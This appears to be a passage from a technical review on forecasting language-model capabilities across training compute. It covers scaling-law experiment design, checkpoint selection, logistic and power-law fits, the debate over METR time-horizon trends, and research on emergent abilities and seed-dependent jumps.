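Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, treat this as a sequential design problem. Their method, SL², starts with a list of possible training runs and their costs. It picks a run, observes the loss, refits the scaling law and picks the next, choosing each run to improve predictions of the loss of larger runs that are too expensive to try. They tested it on 65 scaling laws in eight tasks. One task varied the learning rate and batch size, another the mixture of training data, and another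 the sparsity of the model, meaning how few of its parameters are active at a time. The outcomes were already known, so the tests simulated buying runs by revealing each outcome only when a method picked that run.

Li and colleagues compared SL² with simple rules such as random choice, and with versions of D-optimal and V-optimal design that take cost into account. These two designs refit the law after every run and use the single best fit to choose the next. With few data points, however, a formula with many parameters can often fit equally well in several quite different ways. SL² keeps a set of plausible fits and gives each a weight wₖ. If fit k predicts a value yₖ for a large run, with variance Vₖ, the total uncertainty is

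(sum of wₖVₖ) + (sum of wₖ(yₖ − ȳ)²),

where ȳ is the weighted average prediction. The first sum is the uncertainty within each fit and the second is the disagreement between fits.

Suppose two fits to the early scores of a training run are equally plausible. One predicts a final score of 40% and the other 80%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each fit is 25 squared points, and the variance between their predictions is 400. A V-optimal design based on either fit would target only the variance within that fit. SL² also favors measurements where the two fits predict different scores, since the result would help rule one out.

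The table gives the R² of predictions for the large runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average loss. Li and colleagues set values below −1 to −1. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all the runs for six of the tasks, but 20%, 35% and 50% for the data-mixture and sparsity tasks, where costs vary less. The eight-task figures are simple averages across tasks.

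| Method | Eight tasks, lowest budget | Eight tasks, middle | Eight tasks, highest | Sparsity, 20% | Sparsity, 35% | Sparsity, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fit to all the runs | – | – | 0.71 | – | – | 0.37 |

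D-optimal design was far better than random choice on average, but V-optimal design was clearly better than both. D-optimality uses part of the budget on parameters that hardly affect the prediction. This is wasteful when a law has many parameters, and the laws for learning rate and batch size had about 20 on average. D-optimality is therefore probably not enough on its own for a developer who wants to predict a later score.

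Keeping several fits added much less. SL² beat V-optimal design by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, which is small compared with the variation between laws and repeated trials. Its advantage was larger where several fits remained plausible. At the lowest budget on the sparsity task, it scored 0.31, against 0.12 for V-optimal design. SL²'s score fell to 0.08 without the term for disagreement between fits, and to −0.07 without the term for uncertainty within fits.

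On the sparsity task, D-optimal design did worse than random choice at the two higher budgets. Li and colleagues don't explain this result. A plausible reason is that the laws fit these data badly, since even a fit to all 70 runs reached only 0.37. D-optimal design picks the runs that would be most informative if the law were right, so it may choose poorly when the law is wrong.

Li and colleagues also account for cost, dividing the expected benefit of each run by its cost raised to the power 0.4. With a power of 0, which ignores cost, SL² spent the smallest budget on a few expensive runs, and its average R² was −0.35. With a power of 1, it chose too many cheap runs, and its R² at the highest budget was 0.68 instead of 0.79. Zhang and colleagues use a power of 1, and their balance term may partly offset the same bias towards cheap models, though the settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

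### Why more data sometimes gave a worse forecast

In the table, SL² predicted the large runs better than a fit to all the available runs did, even though SL² used only a subset of the available runs.

This happens because the fit is meant to predict larger runs, but fitting all the data minimizes the average error over the runs in the data, which are smaller. If the law isn't exactly right, no set of parameters fits both small and large runs well, and many small runs can pull the curve towards their own trend. Adding more of them then makes the forecast worse while narrowing the usual confidence intervals.

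To see whether SL² simply avoided cheap runs, Li and colleagues also fitted the laws to the cheapest half and to the most expensive half of each set. The average R² was 0.32 for the cheap half, 0.61 for the expensive half and 0.79 for SL². On the sparsity task, the expensive half scored 0.48 and the cheap half −0.67, so the cheap runs probably did make the fit less accurate there. On average, though, dropping the whole cheap half gave a worse fit than keeping every run, so some cheap runs are useful and the method has to select them.

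The same could happen with checkpoints. A developer might have a hundred early scores from a quick test and only a few late ones. If the logistic curve is only approximately right, the early scores could dominate the fit and move the predicted ceiling or midpoint, even though the late scores are more informative about what comes next. The developer could check for this by fitting the curve with and without the early scores.

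SL² needs the right kind of law to be among those it fits. Li and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable when the law is badly wrong, particularly if there is an abrupt transition that the small runs don't show and the formula can't represent. Keeping several fits doesn't protect against this, because they all use the same smooth formula and can give similar predictions that all miss the jump.

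Their benchmark also excludes the hardest available case, a task with U-shaped scaling (performance gets worse before it gets better), because the laws fitted it poorly even with all the data. For six of the eight tasks, they used the ten formulas with the highest average R² on a public leaderboard. These choices are reasonable for comparing ways to select runs, but they favour methods that assume a known curve. All the laws also predict loss, which usually changes more smoothly than a score on a difficult task.

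### When to stop a run and how many to start

A developer can also save money by ending unpromising runs early. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method called successive halving, which trains every model briefly, stops the ones with the highest loss, divides the next part of the budget among the rest, and repeats. Because small models learn quickly at first and then level off, the early rounds tend to eliminate larger models that would eventually have done better.

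Schram and colleagues therefore add a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts how each loss curve will continue. Their main surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the curves as related random functions. When the curves of small models have begun to level off, it can use their shape to predict the later part of a larger model's curve. The algorithm then keeps the models with the lowest predicted loss instead of the lowest current loss.

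They tested this on 90 loss curves from language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In trials where plain successive halving missed the best result, the surrogate lowered the best loss by 2.2% to 2.8% on average, and by up to 5.5% on synthetic curves. On the real curves, dividing the compute equally among the models gave a best loss 0.7% to 11.5% worse than plain halving did.

The reported compute saving of up to 98.7% is weak evidence for the surrogate, because any method with the same budget would save as much. The figure compares the chosen budget of 10^4 petaFLOP (10^19 FLOP) with the 7.7 × 10^5 petaFLOP needed to train all 20 models in full. A better test is how closely the resulting scaling law matches one fitted to complete curves from the same models. By that measure, the surrogate did better than plain halving in all three comparisons with the larger budget of 10^5 petaFLOP,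 and worse in all three with the smaller budget. A method that helps find a model with a low loss may not help fit an accurate scaling law.

This method also measures only loss, which takes so little compute that nobody has to choose which checkpoints to evaluate. A developer could still use a similar surrogate to predict a compute-intensive test score from curves that take less compute to measure, but Schram and colleagues did not try to predict capabilities or use an information matrix.

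In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide compute among models of different sizes when each size needs many trial runs. Poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, raise the measured loss and distort the scaling law. When they tried 4 or 16 settings per size, they found no visible law. With 64 settings the law was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

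Their rule combines the effect of tuning with the effect of extrapolation. Suppose a developer tries Mⱼ random settings at size j and keeps the best. The remaining error is about

Aⱼ × Mⱼ^(−2/γⱼ),

where Aⱼ reflects how widely the losses vary and γⱼ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions that matter near the best setting. If 100 trials are enough when γ is 2, about 14 give the same accuracy when γ is 1, and about 860 when it is 3.

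An error at one size affects the forecast in proportion to that size's leverage. For a straight line through K sizes, with xⱼ for the logarithm of size, x̄ for its average and x* for the target, the leverage is

hⱼ = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / (sum of (xₖ − x̄)² over all sizes).

With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the leverages are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest size to largest. An error at the largest size therefore changes the forecast by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest size has no effect.

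Let Nⱼ be the cost of one run. Minimizing the sum of |hⱼ| times the tuning error, with total cost fixed, gives

Mⱼ = [2|hⱼ|Aⱼ / (γⱼtNⱼ)]^(γⱼ/(γⱼ + 2)),

where the constant t makes the total cost equal the budget. In the worked example that Lourie and colleagues give, each size costs four times as much to train as the one below it, and γ is 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger ones. Suppose that losses are equally spread out at every size and the budget equals the cost of 1,000 runs of the smallest model. The rule then gives the following allocation.

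| Model size | Relative cost of a run | Leverage | Number of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | −0.5 | 99 | 10% |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 16 | 0.5 | 13 | 22% |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 11 | 69% |

Lourie and colleagues derived a rule that gives most of the runs to the smallest model but more than two-thirds of the compute to the largest. They would still keep a single run at the second size to anchor the fit. They left applying the rule to future work, so no experiment yet shows how well it performs.

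The derivation assumes that the logarithm of loss falls in a straight line, and therefore that there is no irreducible loss, the part that remains however large the model becomes. Yet irreducible loss was the main obstacle to long-range forecasts in the paper's own experiments. Independent fits, each based on 128 runs at four small sizes, agreed near the data but diverged farther out because their estimates of irreducible loss differed widely. The rule also allocates almost nothing to the second size, where extra runs could help show whether the line is straight, a weakness it shares with a classical design that leaves out the middle of a logistic curve.

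The rule may be more useful for elicitation than for checkpoint spacing. A tester who tries several prompts and tools on a checkpoint and keeps the highest score is also searching for the best of many settings, and will underestimate the model if the search is too short. Suppose four evenly spaced checkpoints take the same resources to test, two settings matter at each, and the tester wants to predict the score one step ahead. The same formula would put 29% of the attempts on the first checkpoint, 29% on the third and 41% on the latest. Nobody has shown that elicitation error shrinks at the rate the formula assumes, but searching hardest on the latest checkpoint seems sound for a short-range forecast.

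### Choosing checkpoints within one run

Studies that choose checkpoints within a single run do so mostly to find the best one, and they don't use optimal design. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes one such search. The team used a quick 19-item test to evaluate checkpoints at closer intervals and find the best ones in each run. Scores in the two runs that produced the released models ranged from 14 to 19. Each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that scored at least 18, and the team released the checkpoints from steps 690 and 590.

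A checkpoint can easily score well by luck on a test this short. If it had a 90% chance of passing each item, independently of the others, it would still score 18 or 19 on 42% of attempts. An unbroken stretch of high scores is better evidence than a single peak, although neighbouring checkpoints share some of their errors. The approach resembles sequential design, but it does not model the curve. It is also designed to find a maximum, whereas a safety team usually needs to know when a score began to rise.

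*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how well a developer can pick the best fine-tuning checkpoint with limited validation data, varying the number of validation examples while keeping the training run and candidate checkpoints fixed. Using fewer examples doesn't reduce the number of checkpoints to evaluate, so it would help little when each checkpoint needs its own elicitation. Chen and colleagues faced a tighter limit on checkpoints in their web-search project and left a denser set of tests to later work.

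Researchers who study the course of training often space their checkpoints by judgement. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which tracks how a small model learns grammar, uses checkpoints saved at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. More of them are early because behaviour changes quickly then and storing every step would take too much space. The first three increase by a factor of about 3.5 each time, so they are nearly evenly spaced in log compute. This spacing doesn't use any information about the ability being tested.

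Researchers could test optimal design directly without a new training run. They could take a finished run with a score for nearly every checkpoint, hide most of the scores, and compare how well different schedules recover the hidden ones. The dense checkpoint scores from Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive-testing study would suit this purpose. A trial on them would test the method on real learning curves, but because the scores come from ordinary benchmarks, it would not show how the method performs on long agent tasks or rare dangerous abilities.

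## Do capabilities follow a smooth curve as training compute grows?

Some test scores follow a smooth curve closely enough to forecast, usually when the training recipe stays fixed and the forecast extends only slightly beyond the data. Many other scores fall, change direction or show no trend. All the checkpoint schedules worked out so far assume a logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues' boundary curves gave some support for that shape across released models, but a developer needs it to hold across the checkpoints of a single model.

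### Forecasts that held up

The largest experiment concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such runs, mostly on mathematics. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. In the notation used here, with C for compute and C_m for its value at the midpoint, they fitted

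score = A + (B − A) / (1 + (C_m/C)^b).

This is the logistic curve again, with a slope of b × ln 10 logits per tenfold increase in compute.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to an eight-billion-parameter model's scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve both times. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they allow an error of 2 points.

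These forecasts were easier than they sound. The published fit for the eight-billion-parameter run has its midpoint at 10,909 GPU-hours, an exponent of 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%. By that fit, the model had completed 93% of its rise at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a gain of at most three points, little more than the error margin. The larger model went from 90% to 98%. The runs are good evidence that a logistic curve can describe nearly a whole rise, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the top from the bottom. (The exponent of 1.70 is a slope of 3.9 logits, very close to the 4 in the example run.)

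Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when scores rose quickly and almost in a straight line before the S shape began. A D-optimal design puts one of its four tests at the bottom of the curve, where scores might follow a different curve from the later ones. In the largest run, including the early scores left the fitted ceiling at 64.5%, so an early test would have done no harm. But the less stable recipes often deviated from the curve early on.

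Pretraining, in which the model learns from ordinary text, offers a wider range of compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested checkpoints from Pythia, a family of eight open models, on two sets of 128 mathematics problems. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α.

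The term E₀ remains however much compute the model gets, so it sets the ceiling, at e^(−E₀) for natural logarithms.

To test how far ahead the law could forecast, they set aside the checkpoint with the most training compute, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and fitted the law to checkpoints with less. On grade-school word problems, forecasts for one or a hundred attempts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within a factor of about 30. Fits limited to checkpoints with less compute than this had unstable parameters. Even the reliable forecasts for one or a hundred attempts were off by about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 1%, that means a forecast between 0.6% and 1.6%.

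If the same limit held in the example run, which spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, scores from checkpoints below 10^24 FLOP would be almost useless on their own for predicting the final score, though they could still show when the rise began.

The number of attempts also changes the curve. E₀ was about 2 with one attempt, which puts the ceiling on the success rate near 14%, and nearly zero with a hundred. A tester who can run many attempts therefore has one fewer parameter to estimate, and gets usable scores from early checkpoints that nearly always fail on a single try.

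Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) come closest to the developer's problem in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, where they forecast later scores from earlier checkpoints of the same run. Their method gives the model an expert's written solution and records how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among its top five guesses. A model can improve at this long before it can solve the problem alone. For each benchmark, they selected from 80 such measures the one that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints.

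The selected measures followed a power law in training steps. Power laws fitted to the first 350,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, predicted the measures at about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of each measure's range. A harder test used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. The table gives the absolute error in percentage points for some of the ten benchmarks. The last column gives the errors for a logistic curve in the logarithm of training steps, the model used for the checkpoint designs.

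| Benchmark | From the expert-solution measure | From loss | From training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The logistic curve missed by 5.5 points on average, which may be accurate enough for planning a test but not for replacing it. On HellaSwag, all three fits had an R² above 0.9 within the early checkpoints, so a good early fit did not rule out a ten-point miss. The expert-solution measure had smaller misses overall but was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. All of these results come from one family of checkpoints. The accuracy forecasts cover only multiple-choice tests, and Patel and colleagues have not tried the method on agent tasks.

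### Curves that fall, turn or break

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Scores followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, fell as the loss improved, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

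For a logistic design, 39% is too pessimistic. The tasks with a late upward break fit a sigmoid better than a line, so they count in favour of an S shape. The data also come from many models compared by loss, and one model's checkpoints could behave more regularly. Still, most of the other irregular shapes would upset a schedule in some way:

- A steadily falling score does the least damage. It can follow a logistic curve with a negative slope, which has the same D-optimal points.
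- A score that rises and then falls can look the same at two tests on either side of its peak. A test between them might reveal the peak.
- A score with no trend makes the midpoint and slope meaningless, and the tests can only estimate an average.

The curve's shape can also depend on how the test is run. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that had trained models on the same text and used several of the same benchmarks. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project but rose smoothly in the other, which had used a different number of answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the project whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but a clearer trend in the project with a wider range. One version of another benchmark had errors in its answer key. A curve from an earlier model is therefore a poor prior if the testers have since changed the prompts or the answer format.

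A single training run can also become unstable. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, one early recipe did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of the model's answers. Scores typically fell after a run became unstable and did not recover without intervention. If the highest-compute test in a D-optimal design came after that point, the fitted curve would have too low a ceiling and probably too early a midpoint. A developer can track the share of cut-off answers without using any more of the budget, and place the last test before the run becomes unstable.

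Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested whether a model's recent weight changes, rather than its scores, predict the next ones, using image classifiers and checkpoints from three Pythia models. In the large matrices that do most of the model's computation, recent changes mostly did not predict later ones, apart from small groups of weights that were predictable for a while. In the smallest Pythia model, the direction of change in these matrices at times matched the previous direction less often than expected by chance. Scores can still be smooth when individual weights are erratic, so this is weak evidence against a growth curve. But it does mean that a developer probably can't extrapolate the weights of a future checkpoint from saved ones and test the result.

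### Why the ceiling stays hidden until late

Even when the curve really is logistic, early scores say almost nothing about where it will level off. Far below the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly

score ≈ A + K × e^(sx), where K = (B − A) × e^(−sm).

This is an exponential in x. Early scores can determine the floor, the slope and K, but they can't separate the height of the rise from the midpoint, because K combines the two. Doubling the height and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/s leaves K unchanged. At a slope of 4, the later midpoint corresponds to only 1.5 times as much compute.

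The table compares two such curves, both with a floor of 0 and a slope of 4. The first is the example run, which has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The second has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the number of questions at which the gap between the curves reaches two standard errors.

| Compute (FLOP) | Score, ceiling 100% | Score, ceiling 50% | Questions needed |
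|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 270 million |
| 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.80% | 1.77% | 700,000 |
| 10^24 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 2,600 |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 36 |
| 10^25 | 88.1% | 46.8% | fewer than 10 |

When the early score is a small fraction u, the gap is about u², so the number of questions needed is about 4/u³. Testing a checkpoint with half the score takes eight times as many questions.

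That comparison makes the early tests look better than they are, because it assumes that the tester already knows the slope and K. In the next table, the ceiling, midpoint and slope are all unknown to the tester, and each of three checkpoints gets 1,000 questions. The true ceiling is 100%.

| Compute at the three tests (10^24 FLOP) | Share of the rise at the last test | Standard error of the ceiling |
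|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.32, 1 | 12% | 790 points |
| 0.32, 1, 3.2 | 50% | 42 points |
| 1, 3.2, 10 | 88% | 3.4 points |
| 3.2, 10, 32 | 98% | 0.8 points |

The ceiling can't exceed 100%, so a standard error of 790 points means that the scores contain almost no information about it. The information matrix for those three tests is nearly singular, with a determinant 1.8 million times smaller than for the tests that reach 88%. The cube root of that ratio, the D-efficiency, is 0.8%, so the early tests would need about 120 times as many questions to match the later ones on this measure. To estimate the ceiling as precisely, they would need about 55,000 times as many. D-efficiency understates this gap because it combines all the parameters, and the early tests measure the slope fairly well.

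The problem remains even when the data cover most of the rise. Khatri and colleagues found it hard to fit all the parameters directly, so they searched a grid of ceilings between 45% and 80% instead. The limits of such a grid act like a prior, so a developer who fits early scores this way may get an estimate that reflects only the range they chose.

Until a score is near its midpoint, a developer can therefore ignore the ceiling and use the early tests for what they can measure, which is enough to forecast the compute at which the score reaches a low threshold. The two curves above reach 10% at compute levels only 7% apart, but they reach 40% at levels that differ by a factor of 1.9, and only one of them reaches 60%.

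### The dispute over exponential progress

The same ambiguity has caused a public argument about AI progress over calendar time. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon of leading models has grown roughly exponentially with release date since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

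A sigmoid that starts from zero is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. In the estimates published by METR (2026), the leading models from around the inflection date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4), so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, though the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) plots the next model released after the analysis, which missed the predicted curve. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Growth may eventually level off, but it did not do so at the sigmoid's fitted ceiling.

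The sigmoid had fitted the past data very well. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen the sigmoid to minimize that error, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Measuring error in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss is 17 minutes on a 170-minute horizon but less than half a minute on a 4-minute one.

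Ge and colleagues also concede that the data alone can't rule out either shape, and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They propose a second model in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. When they fit this second model to METR's results for each AI model on each task, instead of to the horizons, the inflection of the reasoning sigmoid falls on 6 June 2026, a year later than the simple curve's.

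METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in the data can give very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available, as the calculation above shows. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out a ceiling. The exponential is also an imperfect description, because METR's estimated doubling time falls from 196 days for models since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A true exponential would give about the same figure for every starting date.

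*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fits four growth curves to the time horizons about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The 95% interval for reaching a 125-year horizon is June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under a faster-than-exponential curve. Under a saturating curve, the horizon almost never reaches even one month. Each interval assumes that its curve has the right shape, so it excludes the largest uncertainty, which is over the shape itself.

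Part of a capability curve's shape may come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability raises a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. They don't challenge the exponential trend. A checkpoint score could jump or stall in the same way if the test has many tasks of one difficulty and few of the next. A design based on the raw score would then choose checkpoints around a jump or stall caused by the test's mix of tasks.

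### Narrow intervals around the wrong curve

Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a power law to their largest run, whose pass rate levelled off near 65%. When fitted to scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 64.5% both times. Refitting without the earliest scores, as suggested earlier, therefore shows that the power law is unreliable here.

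A tester with few tests may have none to drop. Suppose a capability levels off at 50%, like the lower curve in the table, but the tester assumes a ceiling of 100% and uses the two-point design, with 500 questions each at 1.3 × 10^24 and 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The expected scores are 15% and 45%, and a logistic curve with half the true slope passes exactly through both. That curve predicts 88% at the end of the run, with a 95% interval from 81% to 93%, but the true score there is 50%. With 2,000 questions per checkpoint, the interval narrows to between 85% and 91%, because the formula accounts for noise in the scores but not for an error in the assumed curve.

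Testing a third checkpoint would reveal the error. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the way through the run, the fitted curve predicts a score of 65%, but the model would score about 49%. A hundred questions would usually be enough to detect the difference. The tester should write down the prediction before running the test, and add the new score to the fit only after comparing the two.

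## What if a capability appears suddenly or at random?

Testers can fit a curve only to a rise they can see, and some abilities seem to appear without a visible gradual rise. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or result from how people score them.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10^23 FLOP. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at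 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each point on their graphs was a separately trained model, and neighbouring models were far apart in compute. With the example run's slope of 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute, an eightfold increase can raise a score from 14% to 86%. Someone who tested only the models at either end of that increase would see a jump, even though the curve is smooth.

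Wei and colleagues also considered whether the metrics caused the jumps. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss improved steadily in small models whose scores were still near chance. They didn't think the metrics explained every jump, because some occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. As p rises from 50% to 90%, the share of five-token answers it gets entirely right rises from 3% to 59%.

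Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits turned the sudden jump into a steady improvement. Larger test sets also showed that the small models were already above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two metrics that mark an answer as either right or wrong.

Their formula has a consequence that matters for choosing checkpoints. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power of model size N, so that −ln p = (c/N)^a for some constants c and a. The score on L-token answers is then

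exp[−L(c/N)^a].

Multiplying by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a), which moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. A harsh metric therefore delays the rise and hides its beginning. If p is 30%, a five-token answer is right 0.24% of the time, and there is a 78% chance of getting no correct answers on a 100-question test. Scoring the steps of a long task separately would let a tester see the improvement at earlier checkpoints.

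A capability can still show a threshold when it is measured with a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, measuring accuracy and two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability of the correct answer. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This result doesn't establish a jump, though, because the lower half of a logistic curve also stays flat for a long time before bending upward.

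### Identical runs that split into two groups

Most of the early evidence came from one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs generally grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. With only one run at each size, a researcher could see either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

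The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error measure. They also found an abrupt change that wasn't due to sampling. One-layer models failed at every width, and the group of successful runs appeared suddenly once the models were deep enough. Models therefore needed a minimum capacity to succeed, but many runs above it still failed.

For a more realistic test, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every model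 scored about 25% or higher.

A score near zero on a four-option test usually means that the model isn't answering in the required format. This split is therefore mostly about format, and fine-tuning each checkpoint to answer properly might remove it. The grammar experiment avoids that problem. Its training sentences were compatible with two rules for forming questions, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. Although all the six-layer models trained on the same mixture, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

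The training loss gave no hint of these differences. Across 80 seeds it had a single smooth peak.

### What changes inside a model at a jump

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment a capability appears within individual training runs. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 saved checkpoints per run. The tasks were simple, such as finishing a repeated string or continuing a numbered list. They tested each task with a single example and counted it as solved when the model's most likely next token was correct.

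On the copying task, some of the small models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

Most of these checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If the probability rises from 10% to 90% between steps 50,000 and 51,000, the slope is at least 510 logits per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4 in the example run.

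The jumps coincided with changes in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Before the jump, the relevant heads drew on all the earlier tokens about equally. Afterwards, their attention was sparse, meaning they drew on the few tokens that mattered. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. They had picked the 16 heads with the largest effect on the same example, so the recovery would probably be weaker on a new one, but the result is still good evidence that attention was the bottleneck.

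These models are tiny by current standards, but there is evidence from reinforcement learning on somewhat larger ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement in models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on puzzle programs and simulation code. It measured the share of training problems on which a program passed every test. This metric gives no credit for passing only some of the tests, which may account for some of the abruptness.

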